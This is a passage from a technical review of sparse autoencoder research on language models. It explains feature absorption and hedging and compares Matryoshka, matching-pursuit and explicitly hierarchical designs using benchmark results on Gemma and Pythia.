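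Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. In Gemma, absorption again fell as L0 rose. Accidental overlaps can't explain this, since they would become more common with more active latents. Absorption also grew as the width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents had the same problem, both in Gemma 2 2B and in the larger Gemma 2 9B. The main comparison used the same amount of training data for every width, so some of the increase with width might disappear if the wider SAEs trained for longer.

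Standard L1 SAEs had the worst reconstruction and the most absorption, but better reconstruction did not always mean less absorption. A variant that changes the sparsity penalty during training reconstructed activations less well than the Gated SAE but had less absorption. In Pythia-160m, several tests, including the one for absorption, showed substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents spelling and similar concepts too weakly for the tests to work properly.

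It isn't clear how large a difference in absorption scores must be to be meaningful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's measures and advised against using two of them. The audit left out absorption because that score diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality. But one of the six, which tests the single best latent for a concept, resembles the first step of the absorption score. When Chanin used it to compare four similar SAE designs, a different design scored best in each of three training runs. Small differences in absorption between similar SAEs may be just as unreliable.

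### Is spelling a fair stand-in for meaning?

Karvonen and colleagues explain absorption with examples such as pig and mammal, or India and Asia, but they measure it only on first letters. "Short" implies "starts with S" as strictly as "golden retriever" implies "dog", but that implication comes from spelling rather than from one concept being a kind of another.

The best reason to expect similar results for meanings is that the derivation of absorption doesn't depend on what the features represent. If a model represents a dog as "animal" plus a refinement, training favors an SAE that merges the two, just as it favors one that merges "short" with "starts with S".

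How much absorption results is another matter, because spelling differs from taxonomy in ways that affect the amount:

- **The children are single words.** A latent for "short" needs to recognise one token and its variants. A text can refer to a golden retriever as "the retriever", "Bella" or "she", and the strength of "dog" probably varies more across these contexts. In the toy experiments, varying strength left the parent latent weakly active on some inputs and silent on others.
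- **Few children have latents.** Thousands of tokens start with S, and an SAE can afford separate latents for only some of them. If most mentions of dogs involve a breed with its own latent, the dog latent could lose a much larger share of its inputs.
- **The parent is certainly present.** The probes confirm that Gemma's activations contain the first letter, and the prompts ask for it. Ordinary text offers no such guarantee, and where the model doesn't represent "mammal", a silent mammal latent is correct.
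- **There are only two levels.** The task can't show whether "dog" absorbs "animal" while "golden retriever" absorbs both.

The effect of width may not carry over either. Peng and colleagues got encouraging results with their widest SAEs on tests that included places and biological species. Their score was not an absorption rate, so these results do not contradict the evidence that wider SAEs lose more parent concepts, but they are a reason not to assume that this always happens.

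Stecher and colleagues instead searched for hierarchies of meaning among the latents themselves, without labels, and found almost no strict inclusions. They called a link taxonomic only if the parent and child shared at least four of their eight strongest tokens. This result is weak evidence that the models lack taxonomies, because a good parent could easily fail that test. An animal latent's eight strongest tokens might be eight different animals, of which at most one or two would also be among the strongest tokens for "golden retriever".

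### WordNet families in Pythia-160m

The HiPACE study is the closest test on meanings, though it concerns collapse into the parent, the opposite of the fault in the first-letter experiments. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of collapse in public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, using word families from WordNet. Each family has a parent noun and several single-token children. For example, the parent "fruit" could have the children "apple", "banana" and "pear".

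For each family $F$ with $K$ children, they computed a decoder gap:

$$\text{gap}(F) = s_{\text{parent}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{\text{child},j}$$

Each $s$ measures how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a direction derived from the model's activations on the family's words. A large gap means the SAE has a good match for what the family shares and poorer matches for its individual members.

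Their theory gives each family a threshold, the sparsity penalty above which collapse pays off. Families with a high threshold should keep their children and have a small gap, so the correlation between the two should be negative. Zhang and colleagues controlled for the number of children and obtained these rank correlations:

| Layer | Families used to develop the measure | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|
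| 6 | −0.681 (50 families) | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 (50 families) | −0.914 (41 families) |

The right-hand column is the stronger test because the researchers fixed the whole procedure before scoring its families, which have new parents. They had tried several versions of the measure on the first set and chosen the family's average direction for layer 6 and its main direction of variation for layer 11. The correlations hardly weakened in the new families, so they are not just a product of that selection.

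The gap and the threshold come from the same activations, so they might be correlated for any group of words. To check, the researchers replaced each parent's children with words from other families and recalculated the correlation, 500 times. No random regrouping matched the real result at either layer, which gives $p = 1/501$, or about 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws. But when they used the average direction at layer 11 as well, the real families no longer differed clearly from the random groups ($p = 0.108$). The control also did not match word frequency or spelling similarity, so the random groups may differ from real families in those ways.

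Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They added a family's parent direction at layer 6 and measured the change in the logit of the correct parent category relative to the alternatives:

| Change at layer 6 | Median effect |
|---|---|
| add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| subtract the parent direction | −0.0474 |
| add a random direction | −0.0003 |
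| remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The effect of 0.0523 is real but small, changing the odds by about 5%. More importantly, the child direction worked exactly as well as the parent direction, so the experiment shows that something common to the family influences the answer, but it does not separate the effect of "fruit" from that of "apple". Removing the parent direction made little difference, so the model may not depend on it.

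In another experiment, researchers added the stored activation vectors of one to four children and passed the sum through the SAE's encoder. The parent direction became more active as the number of children increased, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.96. This test is easy to pass, because adding vectors with a shared component necessarily makes that component larger.

#### The prediction that failed

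Zhang and colleagues originally planned a different test from the decoder gap. They preregistered it, meaning they fixed the prediction and the criterion for success before seeing the results. For each word in a family, they recorded which latent fired most strongly, then calculated the share of words that had the family's most common top latent. If the children had collapsed into the parent, the same latent should fire most strongly on most of them.

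The predicted correlation with the family's threshold was −0.6 or below, but the measured correlation was +0.41. The researchers traced much of this to family size. By chance, one latent can more easily account for a large share of four words than of ten, and the formula for the threshold also includes family size. Once they subtracted this chance level, the correlations were close to zero. A further test on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.49, which also contradicted the prediction.

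The researchers developed the decoder gap only after their prediction about when latents fire had failed, and they report that failure. The unseen families are a fair test of the decoder gap, but they don't support the earlier prediction.

The gap is calculated from decoder directions alone, and absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction intact. An SAE could therefore have a perfect "fruit" direction and a large gap even if its fruit latent never activated on apples.

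Zhang and colleagues compared encoders with decoders for the latents that most often won in each family. The median cosine between the two was 0.94, which they take as evidence against feature hedging. But hedging would also leave the cosine high, because it tilts the encoder and the decoder in the same way. The figure is more relevant to absorption, which lowers the parent latent's cosine to 0.71 in Chanin and colleagues' two-feature proof. But it can't rule absorption out, because in a TopK SAE other latents can outrank the parent without any change to the parent's encoder.

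Finding absorption in these families would require the method Chanin and colleagues used for letters. For fruit, this means identifying the fruit latent, checking with a probe that "fruit" is present in the activations, and measuring the latent's recall separately for apples, bananas and pears.

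## Training methods that encourage general and specific latents

The standard SAE loss rewards absorption, so more thorough training will not make a dog latent fire on the dogs it misses. Researchers have therefore tried changing the training method. Matryoshka SAEs add loss terms that require a small subset of the latents to reconstruct the input on its own. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time instead of all at once. Neither method needs a list of parent and child concepts.

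### A dictionary inside a dictionary

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and trained several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first $m_1$ latents, the next contains the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width, like Russian nesting dolls. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself, and the loss adds up their errors:

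$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, and the last term revives latents that have stopped firing. BatchTopK or an added penalty enforces sparsity.

To see why this helps, suppose a golden retriever's vector is $d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{golden}}$, with perpendicular directions of length 1. The small dictionary contains the dog latent, and the large one adds the golden retriever latent. On a photograph of a golden retriever, the two possible solutions compare as follows:

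| Solution | Squared error, small dictionary | Squared error, large dictionary | Active latents, small + large |
|---|---|---|---|
| both latents fire | 1 | 0 | 1 + 2 |
| golden retriever latent absorbs "dog" | 2 | 0 | 0 + 1 |

A standard SAE has only the large dictionary, where both solutions reconstruct the photograph perfectly. Absorption uses one fewer latent, so it has the lower loss under any positive sparsity penalty. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption leaves the dog latent inactive, so the small dictionary has nothing to represent the dog and the error rises by 1. If each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ in each dictionary, the total loss is $1 + 3\lambda$ for the correct hierarchy and $2 + \lambda$ for absorption. The correct hierarchy therefore has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

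So nesting favours activation implication but does not enforce it. A strong enough sparsity penalty would still silence the dog latent.

The protection also depends on the order of the latents. If the dog and golden retriever latents are both in the smallest dictionary, no term in the loss uses one without the other, so training still favors absorption, as it does in a standard SAE. If the golden retriever latent comes first, nesting makes absorption worse, because that latent must reconstruct golden retrievers without the dog latent and does so best by including "dog".

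Training tends to give the early places to the latents that reduce the error most. With the lengths above, a dog latent removes 1 unit of error from every dog photograph, while a golden retriever latent that includes "dog" removes 2 units from every golden retriever photograph. The breed latent therefore reduces the total error more if golden retrievers make up over half of the dogs. If the breed-specific part had a squared length of 9 instead of 1, they would only need to make up over a tenth. Common subtypes that the model represents strongly are therefore the most likely to take early places intended for general latents.

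The Matryoshka SAE loss has no term that makes sibling concepts, such as poodle and golden retriever, mutually exclusive. As in a standard SAE, only the general pressure towards few active latents discourages a poodle latent from firing on a golden retriever.

### Results for nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on a synthetic tree of 20 features. A child feature occurred only when its parent did, and siblings never occurred together. They compared a standard SAE with a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when one of their children was active. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true features apart from some small overlaps.

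They found the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general latent that still fired on both.

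The larger tests used Gemma 2 2B and the first-letter task. Bussmann and Nabeshima had originally developed Matryoshka SAEs independently, under the same name and within about a week of each other. The table therefore includes the earlier results that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, reported:

| SAEs compared | Absorption, BatchTopK | Absorption, Matryoshka |
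|---|---|---|
| 2024: layer 8, 36,864 latents, L0 of 32 | about 0.29 | about 0.03 |
| 2025: layer 12, 65,536 latents, L0 of 40 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

These differences are much larger than the small gaps between similar designs that earlier audits found unreliable. In the 2025 comparison, the Matryoshka SAE also used an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE used three.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than the BatchTopK SAE (70% versus 72%). Some loss is unavoidable because absorption is an efficient way to use a limited number of active latents. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its next-token predictions were about equally good with either SAE at the higher L0 values. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

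In the 2024 SAE, about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token were among the first 2,304, which are the general ones, and about 10 were among the other 34,560. This is roughly what we would expect if parent latents keep firing alongside their children. But the general latents also contribute to all five reconstructions, so training would favour them even without a hierarchy.

One reason for caution is that the absorption scores concern spelling, and the evidence on meaning is limited to examples such as the female words. Another is that Bussmann and colleagues also tested models that play chess and Othello, where the correct features of the board are known, and Matryoshka SAEs did not clearly recover them better than other designs. They did slightly worse at high L0, though Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 active latents is a lot for the chess model, which has only 512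 dimensions.

Nesting also doesn't guarantee a reproducible dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the same useful features may not reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level. For example, a good dog latent found in one Matryoshka SAE may be missing from another.

### The price of a small inner dictionary

The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs mix some of the child feature's direction into the parent latent, a problem called feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs therefore reduce absorption but increase hedging.

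If a fifth of dogs are golden retrievers and the small dictionary has no breed latents, the best fixed vector for its dog latent is the average dog, $d_{\text{dog}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{golden}}$. The latent still fires on every dog, so implication holds, but it adds a small golden retriever component to every dog's reconstruction.

The breed latents in the larger dictionary then have to correct the dog latent. Suppose golden retrievers, poodles and huskies each make up a fifth of the dogs. The dog latent adds 0.2 of each breed's refinement, so on a golden retriever the breed latent must add the missing 0.8 of "golden retriever" and subtract 0.2 of "poodle" and 0.2 of "husky". If all three breed latents do this, the cosine between any two of their decoder directions is −0.39, although the true refinements are perpendicular. This case is extreme because it assumes that the small dictionary alone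 determines the dog latent, but it would explain why researchers have found negative overlaps between siblings in Matryoshka SAEs trained on synthetic trees.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the shift along random directions and trained a copy without the new latents for comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far greater at widths of 4,096 and below, but some remained even at 65,536. The innermost dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment had 2,048 latents, which is within the range where hedging was far greater.

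In one case that Chanin and colleagues looked at closely, the new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links. Because "rel" also appears in other kinds of links, the old latent looks like a parent that had been hedging towards its child.

#### Balancing the two faults

Because hedging and absorption change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel, by giving each dictionary's error its own weight $\beta_m$:

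$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\big(\lVert a - \hat{a}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}_m\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. If every weight is 1, this is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. If only the full dictionary has a weight above zero, it is a standard SAE.

They tested this with one parent feature, present in 25% of inputs, and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's inputs. The small dictionary had a single latent. The parent latent showed absorption when the small dictionary had a weight of zero, and hedging when the small dictionary alone determined it. At a weight of 0.25, the SAE was almost perfect. The researchers started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which weights preserve a good hierarchy, but not whether training would find one.

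A single weight can't suit children that occur at different frequencies. When the three children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child, and the rarest child's latent absorbed a little of the parent. Real breeds differ in frequency at least as much, so a dog latent would probably keep traces of common breeds and miss some rare ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but did not test this.

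On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five nested dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step from the largest dictionary to the smallest. With a factor of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, the SAE did better than standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs at finding a concept with one latent and at removing one concept without disturbing others. Absorption remained low. But larger factors did better on a closely related removal test, and the researchers could not explain why.

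Bussmann and colleagues' experiments with the loss are consistent with this. When they weighted each dictionary by the number of latents it added, absorption got worse. With five dictionaries, that scheme gives the innermost one about a seventeenth of the outermost one's weight, much less than 0.32. When they prevented the larger dictionaries from influencing the earlier latents, absorption improved at low L0, but the latents became worse at identifying concepts. Hedging would explain that result, although they did not measure hedging.

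The number of dictionaries involves a similar tradeoff. Compared with five dictionaries, ten gave slightly less absorption but much worse reconstructions, measured by Gemma's predictions, while three gave better reconstructions but more absorption.

### Nesting the number of active latents

Another kind of Matryoshka SAE, designed for the image-and-text model CLIP, nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary. It applies TopK several times to the same input, each time with a larger $k$, and adds up the reconstruction errors. For example, it might reconstruct a photograph using only the 8 strongest latents, then the 16 strongest, then the 32 strongest. This avoids using a single $k$, which may be too large for a plain photograph and too small for a crowded one. The aim is to represent coarse concepts at small $k$ and finer ones as $k$ grows.

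With a nested dictionary, the smallest reconstruction always uses the same early latents, so a golden retriever latent outside that group can't replace the dog latent. Nested sparsity doesn't prevent this replacement, because its smallest reconstruction uses the strongest latents, which can come from anywhere in the dictionary.

In the golden retriever example, separate dog and golden retriever latents leave an error of 1 at $k = 1$ and none at $k = 2$. A golden retriever latent that has absorbed "dog" leaves no error at either level, so in this simple case the loss favors absorption even without a sparsity penalty. The main factor working against absorption is the limited width of the dictionary. The dictionary can't contain a latent for every kind of object, so on many photographs the strongest latent has to be a general one.

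Once a breed has its own latent, nested sparsity therefore does nothing specific to preserve activation implication, where the dog latent is active whenever the breed latent is. It also does not enforce mutual exclusion between breeds, although small values of $k$ leave little room for two breed latents to be active at once.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. A standard encoder computes all its activations in one pass. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) uses an old signal-processing algorithm that works in a loop:

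1. Start with the input (minus a constant offset) as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every latent's decoder direction, and select the latent with the largest.
3. Add that latent to the reconstruction, with the dot product as its activation, and subtract the same amount from the residual.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the residual is small enough.

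If animal, dog and golden retriever have perpendicular directions with squared lengths of 4, 2 and 1, a golden retriever goes through the loop like this:

| Step | animal | dog | golden retriever | Selected | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | animal | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | dog | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | golden retriever | 0 |

The loop selects general parts before specific ones here only because the general parts have larger norms. Each step reduces the squared error by the square of the selected activation, so an extra step never increases it. A user can therefore choose the number of active latents after training. But in a TopK SAE, using more active latents than in training can increase the error.

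If the directions are perpendicular, an encoder that takes all the dot products at once gets the same three activations as the loop. The loop makes a difference when directions overlap. Suppose the golden retriever and poodle directions have a cosine of 0.6. On a golden retriever of strength 1, a one-pass encoder gives the poodle latent an activation of 0.6, unless a threshold or a learned correction suppresses it. The loop selects the golden retriever latent first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing to activate the poodle latent.

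This discourages latents for similar siblings from firing together but doesn't prevent it. If both breeds are present at strength 1, both latents still fire, but after two steps one has an activation of 1.6 and the other 0.64. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by the same team, uses images of handwritten digits to argue that one-pass encoders rely on nearly perpendicular directions, so they have trouble with correlated features.

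Costa and colleagues connect the loop to hierarchies through what they call conditional orthogonality. Directions at different levels of a hierarchy must be perpendicular, while directions at the same level may overlap:

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ are at different levels.}$$

They base this on the geometry that Park and colleagues derived, where it holds between a parent and the refinement that its child adds, though not between the full "animal" and "dog" vectors. The link to the algorithm is that the residual is always perpendicular to the latent just selected. If $d$ is that latent's direction, with length 1, and $r$ is the residual before the step, then

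$$d \cdot \big(r - (d \cdot r)\,d\big) = d \cdot r - d \cdot r = 0.$$

The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the most recent latent, but Costa and colleagues found that in practice it was nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones as well.

MP-SAE does not enforce activation implication, so the dog latent need not fire on golden retrievers. If the dictionary contains a latent that points along the whole golden retriever vector, its dot product with the input is 2.65, the full length of the vector and the highest score a direction of length 1 can get. The loop would select that latent first, leave no residual, and never reach the animal or dog latent. On a poodle, the same latent would score lower, and the general latents could still fire. The loop therefore automatically produces the exceptions that absorption needs, whereas a standard encoder has to learn them. Whether activation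 implication holds depends on which directions training puts in the dictionary.

### The synthetic tree

Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on a tree adapted from the one Bussmann and colleagues used. It has 11 top-level concepts, three of which have three mutually exclusive children. Each active concept's strength varies randomly around 1.5. The researchers varied the cosine between siblings from 0 to 0.9 and compared MP-SAE with a standard SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE.

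With perpendicular siblings, the standard and BatchTopK SAEs showed soft absorption. The correct latents were active, so implication held, but the parent's activation was too low when a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this in some runs but not in others, including two of the four that Costa and colleagues show in detail. Even when it succeeded, sibling latents had negative overlaps, as expected from hedging.

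MP-SAE recovered the tree exactly, including all the activations, when the cosine similarity between siblings was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only partly. At 0.9 every design did badly, and MP-SAE kept the levels separate but captured the similarity between siblings less faithfully.

The comparison somewhat favored MP-SAE. Costa and colleagues trained the other SAEs to reach an L0 of 1.36, the true average, but let MP-SAE add latents until the residual was almost zero or no new latent was selected. MP-SAE was not penalized for extra active latents, so the usual reason for absorption was missing. The varying strengths also made absorption less likely, because a latent that combines parent and child in a fixed ratio can't match inputs in which that ratio changes. The result shows that MP-SAE can represent a hierarchy, but it is weak evidence that MP-SAE resists absorption when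 few latents can be active.

### Matching pursuit on real models

Costa and colleagues then trained SAEs on the activations of four image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer) for ImageNet photographs. With the same number of active latents, MP-SAE reconstructed the activations better than the other designs for all four encoders.

Costa and colleagues also found that MP-SAE's latent directions overlapped more than those of the other SAEs across the whole dictionary, but less among the latents used together on one input. They interpret this as conditional orthogonality, and they found the same pattern in a small language model.

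Absorption could produce this pattern too. A golden retriever latent that has absorbed "dog" overlaps strongly with the dog latent, which raises the overlap in the dictionary. The two latents never fire together on a golden retriever, which keeps the overlap among active latents low. Telling the explanations apart would require checking whether the dog latent fires on golden retrievers, which the image experiments did not test.

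Another experiment used photographs and captions from the COCO collection. Standard SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and text, even though CLIP maps both into one space, while many of MP-SAE's latents responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that MP-SAE's early steps remove what is specific to images or text, leaving the shared content for later steps. However, a latent that recognises zebras in both pictures and captions does not necessarily have a working parent latent for animals. The evidence that MP-SAE captures hierarchies better than other designs therefore comes almost entirely from the synthetic tree.

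Chanin tested absorption directly in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025) by comparing MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin trained them all with about 32,000 latents on the same 300 million tokens, at two sparsity levels (L0 of about 85 and 265).

MP-SAEs again had the best reconstruction, and Matryoshka SAEs had the worst. But Matryoshka SAEs did best on SAEBench's absorption score, while MP-SAEs did much worse than even the BatchTopK SAEs. MP-SAEs also came last when Chanin used the SAEs' latents to detect concepts in more than 140 labelled datasets.

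Chanin's explanation is that the more flexible encoder is better at absorption, which improves reconstruction at a given L0. This agrees with the example above, in which the loop always picks a latent that matches the whole input when one is available. Chanin describes the work as an informal investigation, and it covers only a few SAEs on one layer. The absorption score might also be unsuitable for this kind of encoder, though Chanin could not think of a reason why it would be. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that tests MP-SAE for absorption in a real model, and its result contradicts what the synthetic tree suggested.

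MP-SAEs are also slow, because every step of the loop takes as much computation as a standard encoder's single pass. Training took about a day on one high-end GPU, compared with about two hours for a similar standard SAE. Fixing the number of steps at 85 made training more than three times faster without worsening reconstruction. Chanin recommends BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka SAEs for practical work, and suggests combining matching pursuit with a nested dictionary. The loop puts no pressure on the dog latent to stay active, but the small dictionary's reconstruction error could.

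## Architectures with explicit parent-child links

Nested dictionaries and matching pursuit can produce a dog latent and a golden retriever latent, but neither records that the second belongs under the first. Researchers have to infer the link afterwards from which latents fire together. Three newer designs, H-SAE, Tree SAE and the feature forest, store parent-child links in the SAE itself. H-SAE and Tree SAE prevent a child latent from firing unless its parent fires, while the feature forest only encourages this.

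Before SAEs, as Plascencia notes, Jenatton and colleagues used a penalty to make the active entries of a dictionary follow a tree. Plascencia's experiments put the hierarchy in the data instead and checked whether an ordinary SAE found it. An SAE with a built-in hierarchy needs a different test, because it will produce a tree whatever the data look like.

### H-SAE: a small SAE behind each latent

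In the geometry that Park and colleagues derived, a golden retriever is the "dog" vector plus a refinement. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, turned this into a design called H-SAE. Its top level is a TopK SAE. Each top-level latent also has an expert, a small SAE that contains the latent's children. An input goes through four steps:

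1. The top-level encoder scores all its latents and keeps the $k$ strongest (32 in the main experiments).
2. The expert of each active latent projects the input into a small subspace of 4 or 8 dimensions.
3. The expert scores its 16 or 64 children there and keeps only the strongest one.
4. The decoder adds up the directions of the active parents and their chosen children.

As a formula,

$$\hat a = \sum_{j \in K(a)} \Big( z_j\,d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j\,a) \Big)$$

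where $K(a)$ is the set of active top-level latents, $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and direction of latent $j$, $V_j$ maps the input into the expert's subspace, and $U_j$ maps the result back. On a golden retriever, the dog latent would add the dog direction and start its expert, which would choose the golden retriever child and add the refinement.

The loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert a - \hat a_{\text{top}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

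The second term trains the parents to reconstruct the input without their children, since otherwise a parent could serve only as a switch for its expert. This works like a Matryoshka loss with a low weight on the small dictionary. The third term penalizes one top-level latent's encoder for responding to another's decoder direction, and the fourth is a small L1 penalty. Muchane and colleagues saw no clear change in the hierarchy when they removed the last two, but they kept the third because it leaves very few latents permanently inactive.

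The experts add little computation because only 32 of them run on each input. With 16,384 top-level latents and Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per input. Experts with 4-dimensional subspaces add about 0.6 million, or less than 2%, although together all the experts contain 262,144 more latents.

The design simplifies the theory in two ways. Every parent has the same number of children, whatever concept it represents. An expert with 16 children also has only 4 dimensions, but Park and colleagues predict that 16 mutually exclusive categories form a simplex, which needs at least 15.

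Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B as it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. H-SAEs reconstructed these vectors much better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. With 64 children per expert, an H-SAE matched a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation.

This comparison favors H-SAE, which uses up to 64 active latents (32 parents and 32 children), while the standard SAE uses 32. When Grandien and colleagues gave both designs 64 active latents and about 6,100 latents in total, H-SAE explained less of the variance than the standard SAE on all three image encoders they tested. The claim that H-SAE uses less computation is well supported, but its better reconstruction may come mostly from the extra latents.

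On SAEBench's first-letter test, H-SAE had less absorption than the standard SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. Some absorption is still possible because the top level is an ordinary TopK SAE. If training puts "golden retriever" at the top level instead of under "dog", that latent can keep the dog latent from firing on golden retrievers, as in a standard SAE.

Muchane and colleagues also looked for duplicate latents across languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE, with similar gains for the other pairs. This suggests that H-SAE's latents are more general, but it doesn't test whether a child latent belongs under its parent.

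The study relies on examples for that. One parent responds to marriage, with children for divorce, engagement and the word "marriage" itself. Another responds to question words and has children for "what", "where" and "who". A third represents the San Francisco Bay Area, with a child for Stanford. The groups make sense, but they mix several relations, since a divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is part of the Bay Area.

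### The feature forest: four SAEs with learned links

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four SAEs together on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each has an L0 of about 50 and has to reconstruct the activation vector by itself. A latent can have one parent in the next smaller SAE, so the links form a set of trees, which Luo and colleagues call a feature forest. (They call the model HSAE, but it is a different design from H-SAE.)

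Keeping parents and children in separate SAEs removes the usual cause of absorption between them. The golden retriever latent can include the whole dog direction without making the dog latent redundant, because the smaller SAE still needs it for its own reconstruction. The drawback is that the four SAEs together use about 200 active latents per token.

After every 5,000 steps of ordinary training, the procedure links each latent to the candidate parent with the most similar encoder pattern, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which get no parent. Matching by decoder direction or by how often latents fire together worked about as well.

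Two mechanisms then pull parents and children together. The first is a structural constraint, which adds a penalty for each parent $p$ with a set of children $C(p)$:

$$\rho\,\Big\lVert f_p\,d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c\,d_c \Big\rVert_2^2, \qquad \rho = 0.01$$

Here $f$ is a latent's activation and $d$ its decoder direction. The children's contributions should add up to the parent's. To see what this favours, suppose that the dog part of a golden retriever's vector has a squared length of 4 and each breed's refinement a squared length of 1. Each breed latent contains the dog part, since its SAE has to reconstruct the input without the dog latent. The penalty before multiplying by $\rho$ is then:

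| Latents that fire on a golden retriever | Penalty |
|---|---|
| dog and golden retriever | 1 |
| dog only | 4 |
| golden retriever only | 5 |
| dog, golden retriever and poodle | 6 |

The penalty is lowest when the parent fires with exactly one child, so it encourages activation implication and mutual exclusion. It never reaches zero because the child adds a refinement that the parent lacks. With $\rho$ at 0.01, these differences are small compared with the reconstruction error, so the constraint influences training but does not determine the result.

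The second mechanism, a random perturbation, replaces 5% of the latents' contributions, chosen at random during training, with the summed contributions of their children before the reconstruction error is computed. The error then rises unless the children's summed contributions approximate their parent's.

Luo and colleagues compared the forest with four separately trained SAEs, which they linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. They measured how often a parent was active when its child was:

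| Model and layer | Separate SAEs | Feature forest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.651 | 0.752 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.662 | 0.769 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.729 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 0.309 | 0.347 |

Joint training helped in every case and barely changed reconstruction. But a parent in Gemma was still inactive for 20% to 25% of its children's firings, and in Qwen3 4B for about two thirds. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method causes this or some of the activations are not hierarchical.

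They also predicted each parent's activity from its children, counting the parent as active if at least one child was. The number of wrong predictions fell from 36.1 with separate SAEs to 21.3 with the forest. It rose to 29.7 without the structural constraint but only to about 22.2 without the perturbation, so the constraint accounts for most of the improvement. Forcing every latent to have a parent also raised the number, to 24.0.

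On SAEBench, the largest SAE in the forest had an absorption score of 0.078, compared with 0.156 for a separately trained SAE of the same size. Both explained 71% of the variance. At 2,048 latents, both kinds of SAE had little absorption. Luo and colleagues had not set out to reduce absorption. They point to the similar result for Matryoshka SAEs as a sign that hierarchical training helps in general.

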